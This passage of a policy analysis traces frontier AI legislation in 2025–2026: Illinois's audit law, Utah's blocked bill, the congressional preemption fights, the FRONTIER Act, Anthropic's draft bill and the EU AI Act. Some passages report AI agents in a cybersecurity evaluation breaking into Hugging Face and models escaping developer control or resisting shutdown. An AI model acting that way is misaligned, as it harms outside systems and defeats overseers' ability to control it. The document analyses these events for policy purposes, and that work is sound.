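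Two smaller amendments to SB 315 followed. The third amendment removed a sentence that would have limited local rules on AI disclosures. The Senate's fourth and last amendment, on 21 May, presumably removed a clause in the second, since the enacted text omits it and the House made no amendments. The clause said that a company would not be responsible, as a frontier developer, for versions of its model that unrelated people created. It dealt with the same problem that had caused so much trouble for SB 1047, but it mattered less here because SB 315 doesn't require developers to prevent all harmful uses.

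### Why the audits survived

The audit requirement probably passed mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill that included it. When companies that will have to pay for audits accept them, legislators have less reason to believe that audits are unworkable. Anthropic also took part in drafting the bill, which gave it a chance to protect its confidential information without asking legislators to remove the audits.

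Trade groups still objected. TechNet argued that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which had spent heavily against AI regulation in New York, called audits an expensive requirement for start-ups with few or no lawyers. His objection resembles the false claims about SB 1047, because the audits apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Kudon replied that this "is actually not that much money" as AI grows, but a company with that much revenue can afford a lawyer.

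Kudon had a better argument about consistency. Companies had wanted three states to follow the same framework, and Illinois was departing from it. But his complaint also shows how far the industry had moved since 2024, when trade groups opposed the framework itself. By 2026 he was objecting mainly that Illinois had added to it.

Illinois took most of the additions from other states. The 72-hour reporting deadline, the fines of up to $1 million and then $3 million, and the fees for large developers came from New York, and a whistleblower section came from California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to the three states, to which Illinois added mandatory audits, stronger internal reporting for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI regulation. Edly-Allen could therefore defend most of her bill by pointing to laws that companies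 already had to obey, and concentrate on the audits.

The law contains some version of five of the eight provisions on the checklist, compared with four each in SB 53 and New York's final law. It lets companies release a model whatever the auditor finds, whereas one draft of SB 1047 would have required an auditor's certificate before release. An auditor can report that a developer followed its framework perfectly even if the framework is vague. Such an audit demands much less than a test of whether the model is safe, which helps explain why frontier developers accepted it.

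Sponsors also claimed that the market for audits had developed. In Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, said a working group of legislators had looked for firms able to do the work. It found small specialist firms and large accounting firms, so, he said of the audit requirement, "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill". Critics of the 2025 report to Newsom had argued that the field was too immature. Didech's answer doesn't fully address that objection, because an accounting firm may be able to check whether a company followed its procedures but not judge whether they are any good.

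Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators who depend on developers for payment have a conflict of interest. They also cite reports that developers have restricted evaluators' access and given them too little time. Illinois bars payments that depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. California took a different approach in September 2026 with SB 813, which sets up a system for approving evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use an approved evaluator.

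Edly-Allen's opening position helped to some extent. She had asked for audits in February, so the demand was already familiar when SB 315 appeared, and she had a milder bill in reserve. But she got the audits without first asking for something much stronger. The case is evidence that a sponsor can keep an ambitious provision by fixing it, rather than evidence for padding the opening request.

Some supporters worried that the bill was too modest. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that its standards could lead to stronger laws or become "locked in as the long-term norm". The agenda-setter model implies the same danger. So far, though, New York and Illinois have both added to what California had enacted.

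### Utah's HB 286

Utah's bill would have required less than Illinois's law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 on 19 January 2026. The version revised on 28 January, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a public safety plan. A developer would also have needed a child-protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The table compares this version with Illinois's law.

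| Provision | Illinois SB 315 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on unsafe release | None | None |
| Enforcement before harm | Fines for violations, even without harm | Same |
| Shutdown duty | None | None |
| Independent audits | Annual from 2028 | None; the developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| New regulator | None; an existing agency receives reports | Same |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
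| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable even without harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff who report dangers; other employees who report violations | Employees generally |
| Child protection | None | Published plan and incident reports |

Utah's HB 286 was milder overall than the Illinois bill, and nothing in it was as novel or intrusive as Illinois's annual audit. But companies had some reason to prefer the Illinois bill on two points. HB 286's rule on stolen weights would have closed the gap that safety advocates complained about in SB 53, and its whistleblower protection covered engineers outside safety teams.

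A House committee approved the bill unanimously. Utah Policy's announcement of the bill, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, claims that 90 per cent of Utah voters supported it. Campaigners often get such figures by asking about a bill's aims without mentioning its drawbacks, but there is no sign of strong public opposition.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the office was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". PPC Land (2026) calls this the first known case of the White House intervening directly with a Republican-led legislature to stop AI regulation.

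The letter offered Fiefia nothing to negotiate over. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, published by Model Republic, a newsletter critical of the White House, reports that officials spoke to Fiefia several times and told him no changes would help. Mintz (2026) notes that President Trump's December 2025 executive order had hinted at an exemption for state child-safety laws. If Fiefia included child protection partly to qualify for that exemption, the attempt failed.

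If the White House wanted no state regulation of frontier developers and Utah had none, the strongest bill the White House would accept in the agenda-setter model was at 0. It would have objected whether Fiefia opened at 2 or at 10, and no concession short of withdrawal would have changed that.

But the White House can't veto a Utah law. Its objection mattered because Utah's Republican leaders chose not to defy it, and calling the bill "unfixable" may have been a bargaining position. After the letter arrived, the legislature was still moving quickly on a separate bill on companion chatbots, according to News From The States. Fiefia might therefore have saved his child-protection plan by dropping the rules on catastrophic risk, but he would have lost most of what made HB 286 a frontier AI bill.

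Conservatives disagreed about the White House's decision. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended HB 286 as a "measured bill" that created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no general right to sue. That description was fair, except that the bill would have let whistleblowers sue over retaliation.

Accounts differ on where the bill stopped. News From The States reported during the session that it had been "circled", or put on hold, on the House floor. Broadband Breakfast later reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) that it died in the Senate. If the bill never left the House, a letter to the Senate's leader was enough to stop it before senators had to vote.

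Fiefia's career didn't suffer. On 23 June he beat Dan McCay, a sitting Republican senator, in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. The result makes it harder to argue that Republican voters will punish a legislator for defying the White House on AI, though voters had many reasons besides HB 286 to choose between the two. Fiefia also signed a letter from 203 state lawmakers against a proposed federal freeze on state AI laws. As a senator he could bring back his bill in 2027, but Broadband Breakfast raised this as an open question in late November and reported no commitment from him.

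### Why the outcomes differed

Party control explains much of the difference, mainly because Utah's leaders had more to lose from a quarrel with a Republican president than Illinois's Democratic leaders did. Republicans in both states had supported the bills. Every voting member of the Illinois House backed SB 315, and Curran became a co-sponsor after the Senate amended the audit rules. Utah's Republicans had supported HB 286 in committee.

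Trump had already issued his order against state AI rules, so Illinois legislators faced federal discouragement too, but they cited the lack of action in Washington as a reason to proceed. If White House officials privately lobbied Illinois Republicans, it had no visible effect.

The companies' positions also differed between the two states, or at least how much they said publicly did. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic started with rival bills and ended up supporting the same one, while trade groups fought the audits. In Utah, opposition from the White House stopped the bill. Developers' support may offset complaints from their trade groups, but it wouldn't have changed the White House's objection, which was based on its own agenda.

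Illinois had better timing as well. Fiefia's bill had been public for less than four weeks when the White House wrote to Cullimore, and KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* describes it stalling in the final days of the session. Fiefia had little time to rebuild support. By the time Edly-Allen filed her new text in May, New York had finished amending its law, and Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. The Illinois governor also promised to sign the bill on the day it passed.

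So the cases show that the milder bill doesn't always do better, but they reveal little about how often it does. Suppose milder bills pass 80 per cent of the time and stronger ones 50 per cent. The stronger bill would then pass and the milder one fail in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent of random pairs. If strength made no difference and every bill had a 65 per cent chance of passing, that would happen in 0.65 × 0.35 = 23 per cent of pairs. The outcomes in Illinois and Utah are a little over twice as likely if strength doesn't matter, which is weak evidence even before accounting for party, timing and the White House.

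## The US Congress: from a ten-year ban on state rules to the FRONTIER Act

In Congress, opponents of AI regulation made the first demand because they wanted a federal law that would override state rules, whereas in the states, companies that disliked a bill could usually defend existing law. Their opening proposal, in 2025, was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Congress had not enacted any version of it by the start of December 2026. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois passed the kind of law that the ban would have blocked.

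### A ban that lost by 99 votes to 1

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI regulations to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The ban would not have created any federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it while most large AI companies were seeking closer ties with the administration, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*.

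Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the Senate effort to pass the ban. Shortly before the vote he agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the ban, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including certain protections for children online. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the ban was certain to lose. His failed compromise had halved the length of the ban without offering any federal rules in return, and a legislator worried about what AI might do next year gains little if a ban ends in 2030 instead of 2035.

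### From ten years to three

Trump tried again in November 2025. He said that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" and asked Republicans to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, or into a separate bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the party was considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed.

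On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out, but lawsuits and funding threats might persuade a state to weaken or drop its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado's governor had been uneasy about the old law since he signed it, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

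The White House followed with a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. The package would at least have given Democrats something they wanted, though on a different subject.

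Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first proposal to exchange preemption for rules on frontier AI. They released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, and the audit and transparency duties would have expired along with the preemption after three years.

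| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal safety duties in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | Most AI regulation, for ten years | None | Senate removed it |
| June 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise | Most AI regulation, for five years, with exemptions | None | Blackburn withdrew |
| December 2025 | Executive order | None directly; lawsuits and loss of funding | None | In force |
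| March 2026 | White House framework | Those that conflict with a national standard | "Minimally burdensome" | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and six-monthly audits | Authors split it into smaller bills |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers in three areas | Audits, licensed evaluators and a power to suspend models | Pending |
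| November 2026 | Trahan's outline | Only laws weaker than the federal one | More than in July | No full text yet |

### Whether the first demand helped or hurt

If we look only at the ban's length, the opening demand seems to have worked as an anchor. The length fell from ten years to five and then to three, much as it might have if the two sides had kept settling halfway between the latest demand and no ban. Trahan, a Democrat, backed a three-year freeze that might have looked extreme if nobody had proposed ten.

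However, the supporters of preemption also changed what they offered in return. They proposed no safety duties in 2025 and a substantial list of them in 2026, so they were offering much more for much less preemption. They would also probably have asked for preemption even if the ten-year ban had never been proposed, because Congress often overrides state rules when it regulates an industry nationally, and companies had been complaining about inconsistent state laws since SB 1047.

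The evidence that the ban damaged later proposals is stronger. Groups that had organised against it could reuse their arguments, allies and contacts with little extra effort. A strong safety bill creates the same problem when companies keep fighting it after the sponsor has made concessions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation", days before she released a much narrower proposal. Its president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn the existing floor of state protections into a federal ceiling.

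The draft's wording gave critics further grounds for objection. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. In the letter that Utah's Doug Fiefia signed, state lawmakers objected that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). One of those leaders, Ted Lieu, had previously led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

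Delay also worked against the supporters of preemption. A company that opposes a state bill can wait, but one that wants Congress to override the states has a weaker bargaining position each time another state passes a law. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* made this argument in late May, just after the Illinois House passed its audit bill. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the state laws, said that safety advocates had "a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Transformer predicted that any federal deal would now have to include outside audits.

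Obernolte and Trahan's draft included audits a week later, though the two had probably settled on them before the Illinois vote. But Transformer was right about the general direction. A federal bill with basic transparency rules would have been stronger than almost any state law on frontier AI in 2025, but weaker than three state laws by the summer of 2026.

Even supporters of preemption came to accept that they would have to offer more. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws would take bipartisan compromise. The ten-year ban seems to have hurt its supporters more than it helped them, mainly because they spent a year asking for it while the states were passing laws.

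### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan divided their draft into smaller bills so that fewer committees would have to consider each one. On 23 July they introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, which has three tiers of duties. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

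| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
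| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

Like the audit in Illinois, the annual audit would check whether a company has followed its own framework. The continuing assessment goes further than any of the three state laws. An "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough. A company with a vague framework might pass the audit but fail the assessment.

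The standard for passing is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could be quite permissive. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the developer could pass without reducing the risk any further. The Commerce Department could set stricter minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, but a department that wanted light regulation could set weak ones.

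Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, although each very large developer would still choose its own verifier.

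The bill is stronger than the state laws in other ways too. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights, whereas California, New York and Illinois generally require a report only after someone has been hurt. Developers that break the transparency, reporting, audit or assessment rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that went 30 days without publishing its framework could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

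A company could spend billions of dollars on training and still avoid most of the duties if it had not yet earned $50 million. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't extend these duties to such a company, or to one that had found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect before any hearing and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

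This is less than a general ban on unsafe release, because developers wouldn't have to prove that a model was safe before releasing it. The official summary also doesn't list a duty to build a shutdown mechanism or the whistleblower protections from the June draft. But the bill contains some version of at least five of the eight provisions on the checklist, although its Republican sponsor had spent months trying to limit state regulation. Democrats could accept preemption in exchange for strong provisions, a trade that sponsors in the states had been unable to offer.

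The preemption is narrower than in June. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. They could still regulate the use of AI and protect children. The word "new" suggests that existing laws would survive, but the official summary says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The summary mentions no expiry date, so companies might get a permanent ban in return for accepting a narrower one.

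In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far a bill should go.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to outside evaluation. In exchange, it would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The draft offered the same general bargain as the FRONTIER Act but would give the government less power over developers.

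The main difference was how the government could stop a dangerous model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Those figures came from California's law, and the FRONTIER Act uses them too.

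| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model? | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| When does a court get involved? | After the order, if the developer challenges it | Before the order |
| Can other federal agencies suspend a model for this reason? | No | No |
| Who approves the outside evaluators? | Commerce licenses them | Evaluators register, but need no licence |
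| Can Commerce write detailed safety rules? | Yes | Hardly at all |

Anthropic had recent reasons to worry about giving officials this power. The Pentagon had banned the company in February. In June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* attributes that suspension to export controls. A court hearing would have protected Anthropic against an official with a grudge, but it would also have let a reckless developer delay a justified order until the case ended.

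### The objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had supported SB 1047, called the draft unacceptable. He argued in his thezvi post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that Anthropic was asking for less than a bipartisan bill already offered, while support for regulation was growing. He also objected to the timing because Republicans controlled Congress until January, which probably made this the last good opportunity for companies to win broad preemption. He saw no reason for a company that promotes safety to help them.

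Nathan Calvin of Encode concluded that the draft would leave people less protected than they already were. He thought it would prevent state courts from suspending a model to protect the public and make it very hard for the federal government to do so. Commerce would have to explain in detail why nothing else could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, but the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

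Calvin was claiming that Anthropic's draft would make things worse, which is a more serious charge than calling it modest, because a weak law can still improve on the status quo. Whether he is right depends partly on how readily state courts would use their general powers against a frontier developer, which nobody knows. The draft would also have created evaluation duties that most states don't have, so the overall comparison is less clear than his comparison of blocking powers.

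Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, was more positive. He called the draft a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and credited Anthropic with going further than other frontier developers. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping auditors in place continuously and giving them better access to information. He could also see why someone who cared about safety might not trust the executive branch with broad emergency powers.

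Bullock criticised the decision not to license evaluators. A developer that can hire any evaluator on a register has a reason to choose the cheapest and least demanding one, and evaluators who want the work will compete to be that firm. Anthropic's draft barred payments that depended on the result, but Illinois's law does too and still has this weakness.

In June, Anthropic published a policy framework saying that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have preempted any state law.

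### Anthropic's reply and the value of an opening

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days, in comments Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law. He also said that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass any bill that didn't limit state or federal regulation.

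He defended the court procedure as a reasonable safeguard for a substantial power, and compared it with how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He accepted that the standard couldn't be "so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". Mowshowitz answered that an ordinary workplace hazard can't cause permanent loss of control over the future, so the government should be able to suspend a model first and argue afterwards. He also pointed out that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the company.

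Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds. Mowshowitz thought they were plainly too high after a July incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that such an incident would not trigger anything under the draft. That seems too strong, because according to Cimino, developers would have to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. But the government couldn't have suspended the model unless it could also show an imminent risk of far greater damage.

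Anthropic promised to change the draft and told lawmakers that the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the new wording would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. The company was also considering stricter incident reporting and ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the draft as early and private.

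Cimino and Mowshowitz disagreed about what an opening text is for. Cimino presented the draft as a translation of existing ideas that lawmakers could build on. Mowshowitz regarded it as a "template or anchor" and assumed that the final law would be even weaker. On a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules, if a safety-minded developer opens at 4 and other companies want 0, a legislator who splits the difference ends up at 2, rather than the 3 that would result if the developer had opened at 6.

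That argument assumes that legislators settle midway between opening positions, whereas Anthropic may have been trying to find the strongest bill that reluctant Republicans would accept. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later defended this approach, arguing that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation, so a narrow one was most likely to become law. Cato also liked the draft's clear thresholds and its requirement that a judge approve any suspension.

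The two sides also disagreed, in effect, about the value of waiting. In an invented example, a modest deal worth 4 points would certainly pass in December. If safety advocates wait, they have a chance p of a law worth 7, and otherwise they keep the state laws, which are worth 2. Waiting is better when

7p + 2(1 − p) > 4

which means a chance above 40 per cent. If more states legislate and the state laws become worth 3, waiting is better with any chance above 25 per cent. Mowshowitz had good reason to think that the states would keep adding laws, but Cato's point about the veto is a reason to think that p is low.

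The backlash shows that a modest opening position can also provoke organised opposition. Most of Anthropic's critics supported regulation, and the company would have needed their help to pass a bill. They were angry partly because they expected more of Anthropic than of a trade group. Anthropic conceded more in a few days than most trade groups did in the whole SB 53 campaign, perhaps because it cared more about what these critics thought.

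### Trahan's revision after the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This gave Democrats a reason to ask for more, although the question combined two subjects, and voters angry about a data centre's electricity use may have had no opinion about audits of frontier models.

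On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a stronger FRONTIER Act. The main change was a switch to floor preemption, which would displace state laws weaker than the federal one and leave stricter ones in force. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

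The outline reverses much of the original bargain. Companies had wanted preemption so they could follow one set of rules, but a floor would let every state add its own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly by speeding up AI adoption and raising tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if the estimate were right, a floor would deliver only a fraction of the savings, so companies would have less reason to accept audits in return.

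It would also be hard to decide which state laws count as stricter. Suppose a state requires developers to report thefts of model weights within 72 hours, but only if the thefts lead to injury, while the federal law allows 15 days but covers every theft. Congress could tell courts to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole, and the state's deadline might survive under only one of these approaches.

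The agenda-setter model suggests that floor preemption makes a veto more likely. Suppose state laws hold companies to a strictness of 4 and the president wants 2. He might sign a bill that overrides the states with a national rule at 3, because that would move the law closer to what he wants. With floor preemption, a federal rule at 3 would leave those companies at 4, and a rule at 5 would move them further from his ideal. No bill with floor preemption could reduce the regulation those companies already face. To get his signature, Trahan would need him to change his mind or to want something else in the bill.

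To override a veto, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if everyone votes. They are also four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Obernolte's support therefore remains valuable, and Trahan's outline may itself be a strong opening position that she will soften to win him back. She will probably have to start again anyway, because bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January.

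The summer's incidents make it harder to say what caused the shift. Anthropic said it had extended its draft to cover models used only inside a company, a change Mowshowitz thought would have been impossible before the Hugging Face incident. Trahan released her outline after both the incidents and the election, and the election changed who would vote on her bill. The incidents may explain why she added new subjects, and the election may explain why she thought she could drop her Republican partner's version of preemption.

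### Kill switches and bans on superintelligence

Other members of Congress have taken much stronger opening positions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys their proposals as of 18 November.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
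| AI Kill Switch Act | Representative Ted Lieu | Require developers to be able to shut down their systems; let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Representative Ro Khanna | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist; criminal penalties for some company employees | Planned |

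Lieu's bill revives the shutdown duty that disappeared from state bills after SB 1047. The duty might now meet less opposition, because a company whose agents have escaped its control will find it awkward to argue against having to be able to shut them down. But the duty still poses a problem for open models, and how strongly their supporters object will depend on whether the bill covers only systems under the developer's control.

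The Sanders–Casar bill has a different drafting problem. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep operating when someone tries to shut the system down. If one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models that developers already use to write code for the next generation. If a model had to meet every criterion, a developer could argue that a dangerous system fell just short.

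These bills could help Trahan by making hers look moderate, but the research on radical flanks gives only weak support for this, because the effect came from radical tactics rather than radical demands. The bills could also push her towards a stronger text, and further from Obernolte, if Democrats who have endorsed a pause refuse to vote for audits alone. She may already be moving in that direction, since her new provisions address recursive self-improvement, which Khanna wants to prohibit, but the incidents could also explain those provisions.

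Members have also put some strong demands into separate bills. Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, and Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a similar proposal. Because the FRONTIER Act leaves out liability, companies can fight one bill without fighting the other. Wiener instead combined enforcement before harm, audits and a shutdown duty in a single bill, SB 1047. He won a seat in the House in November, and his federal agenda again includes independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them.

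## The EU AI Act: rules for general-purpose models, from Parliament's text to enforcement

The European Union agreed on binding rules for the most capable AI models in December 2023, two months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The rules are part of the AI Act, which also covers AI in hiring, policing and medical devices. The European Parliament had asked for strict duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, while the EU's three largest countries initially wanted no binding duties. The final text kept most of Parliament's duties but applied the strictest ones to only a few models.

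### Bargaining between two written positions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law. Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national governments vote, then amend the draft separately. Negotiators for the two meet with the Commission in talks called a trilogue to try to merge the two versions. Both Parliament and the Council must approve the result.

An opening position in a trilogue is a formal mandate. A single American legislator can introduce a strong bill, but Parliament's negotiators start from amendments that a majority of voting members has approved. This makes it harder to pad the position with demands to trade away, because hundreds of members would have to vote for provisions they didn't want. It also makes the position harder to abandon, since the same members will vote on the final deal.

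The government that holds the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for the others and needs their consent to make concessions. In the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a restricted note written on 28 November, the Spanish presidency set out a compromise on general-purpose models and asked the other governments whether they could accept it. Spain also told them that it intended to insist on the Council's position in a dispute over who would control later changes to the rules, but asked where they could give way. If Parliament's negotiators had seen the answers, they would have known where the Council might concede.

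The Council's voting rules give large countries a lot of power. A law normally needs the support of 55 per cent of governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four or more governments representing more than 35 per cent of the population can block it. Germany, France and Italy represent about 47 per cent, so they needed only one other government, of any size, to stop the Act.

But they would have stopped the whole Act, including the parts they liked. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Council had adopted its position on the Act unanimously. Parliament also faced an election in June 2024, so failure to reach a deal in December 2023 might have delayed the law for a year or more. An American governor who dislikes a frontier AI bill can veto it without losing anything else.

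### How the two positions formed

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 imposed no duties on general-purpose models as a class. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the proposal's rules varied with the risk of each system and borrowed from product safety law. Risk depended on what a system was for, so software that screened job applicants was high-risk, while a spam filter was subject to almost no rules. This approach doesn't work well for a model that can do both jobs and thousands of others.

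Parliament and the Council both added rules for general-purpose models that the Commission hadn't proposed. If the Commission's original proposal had anchored the result, the final law would have said little or nothing about these models.

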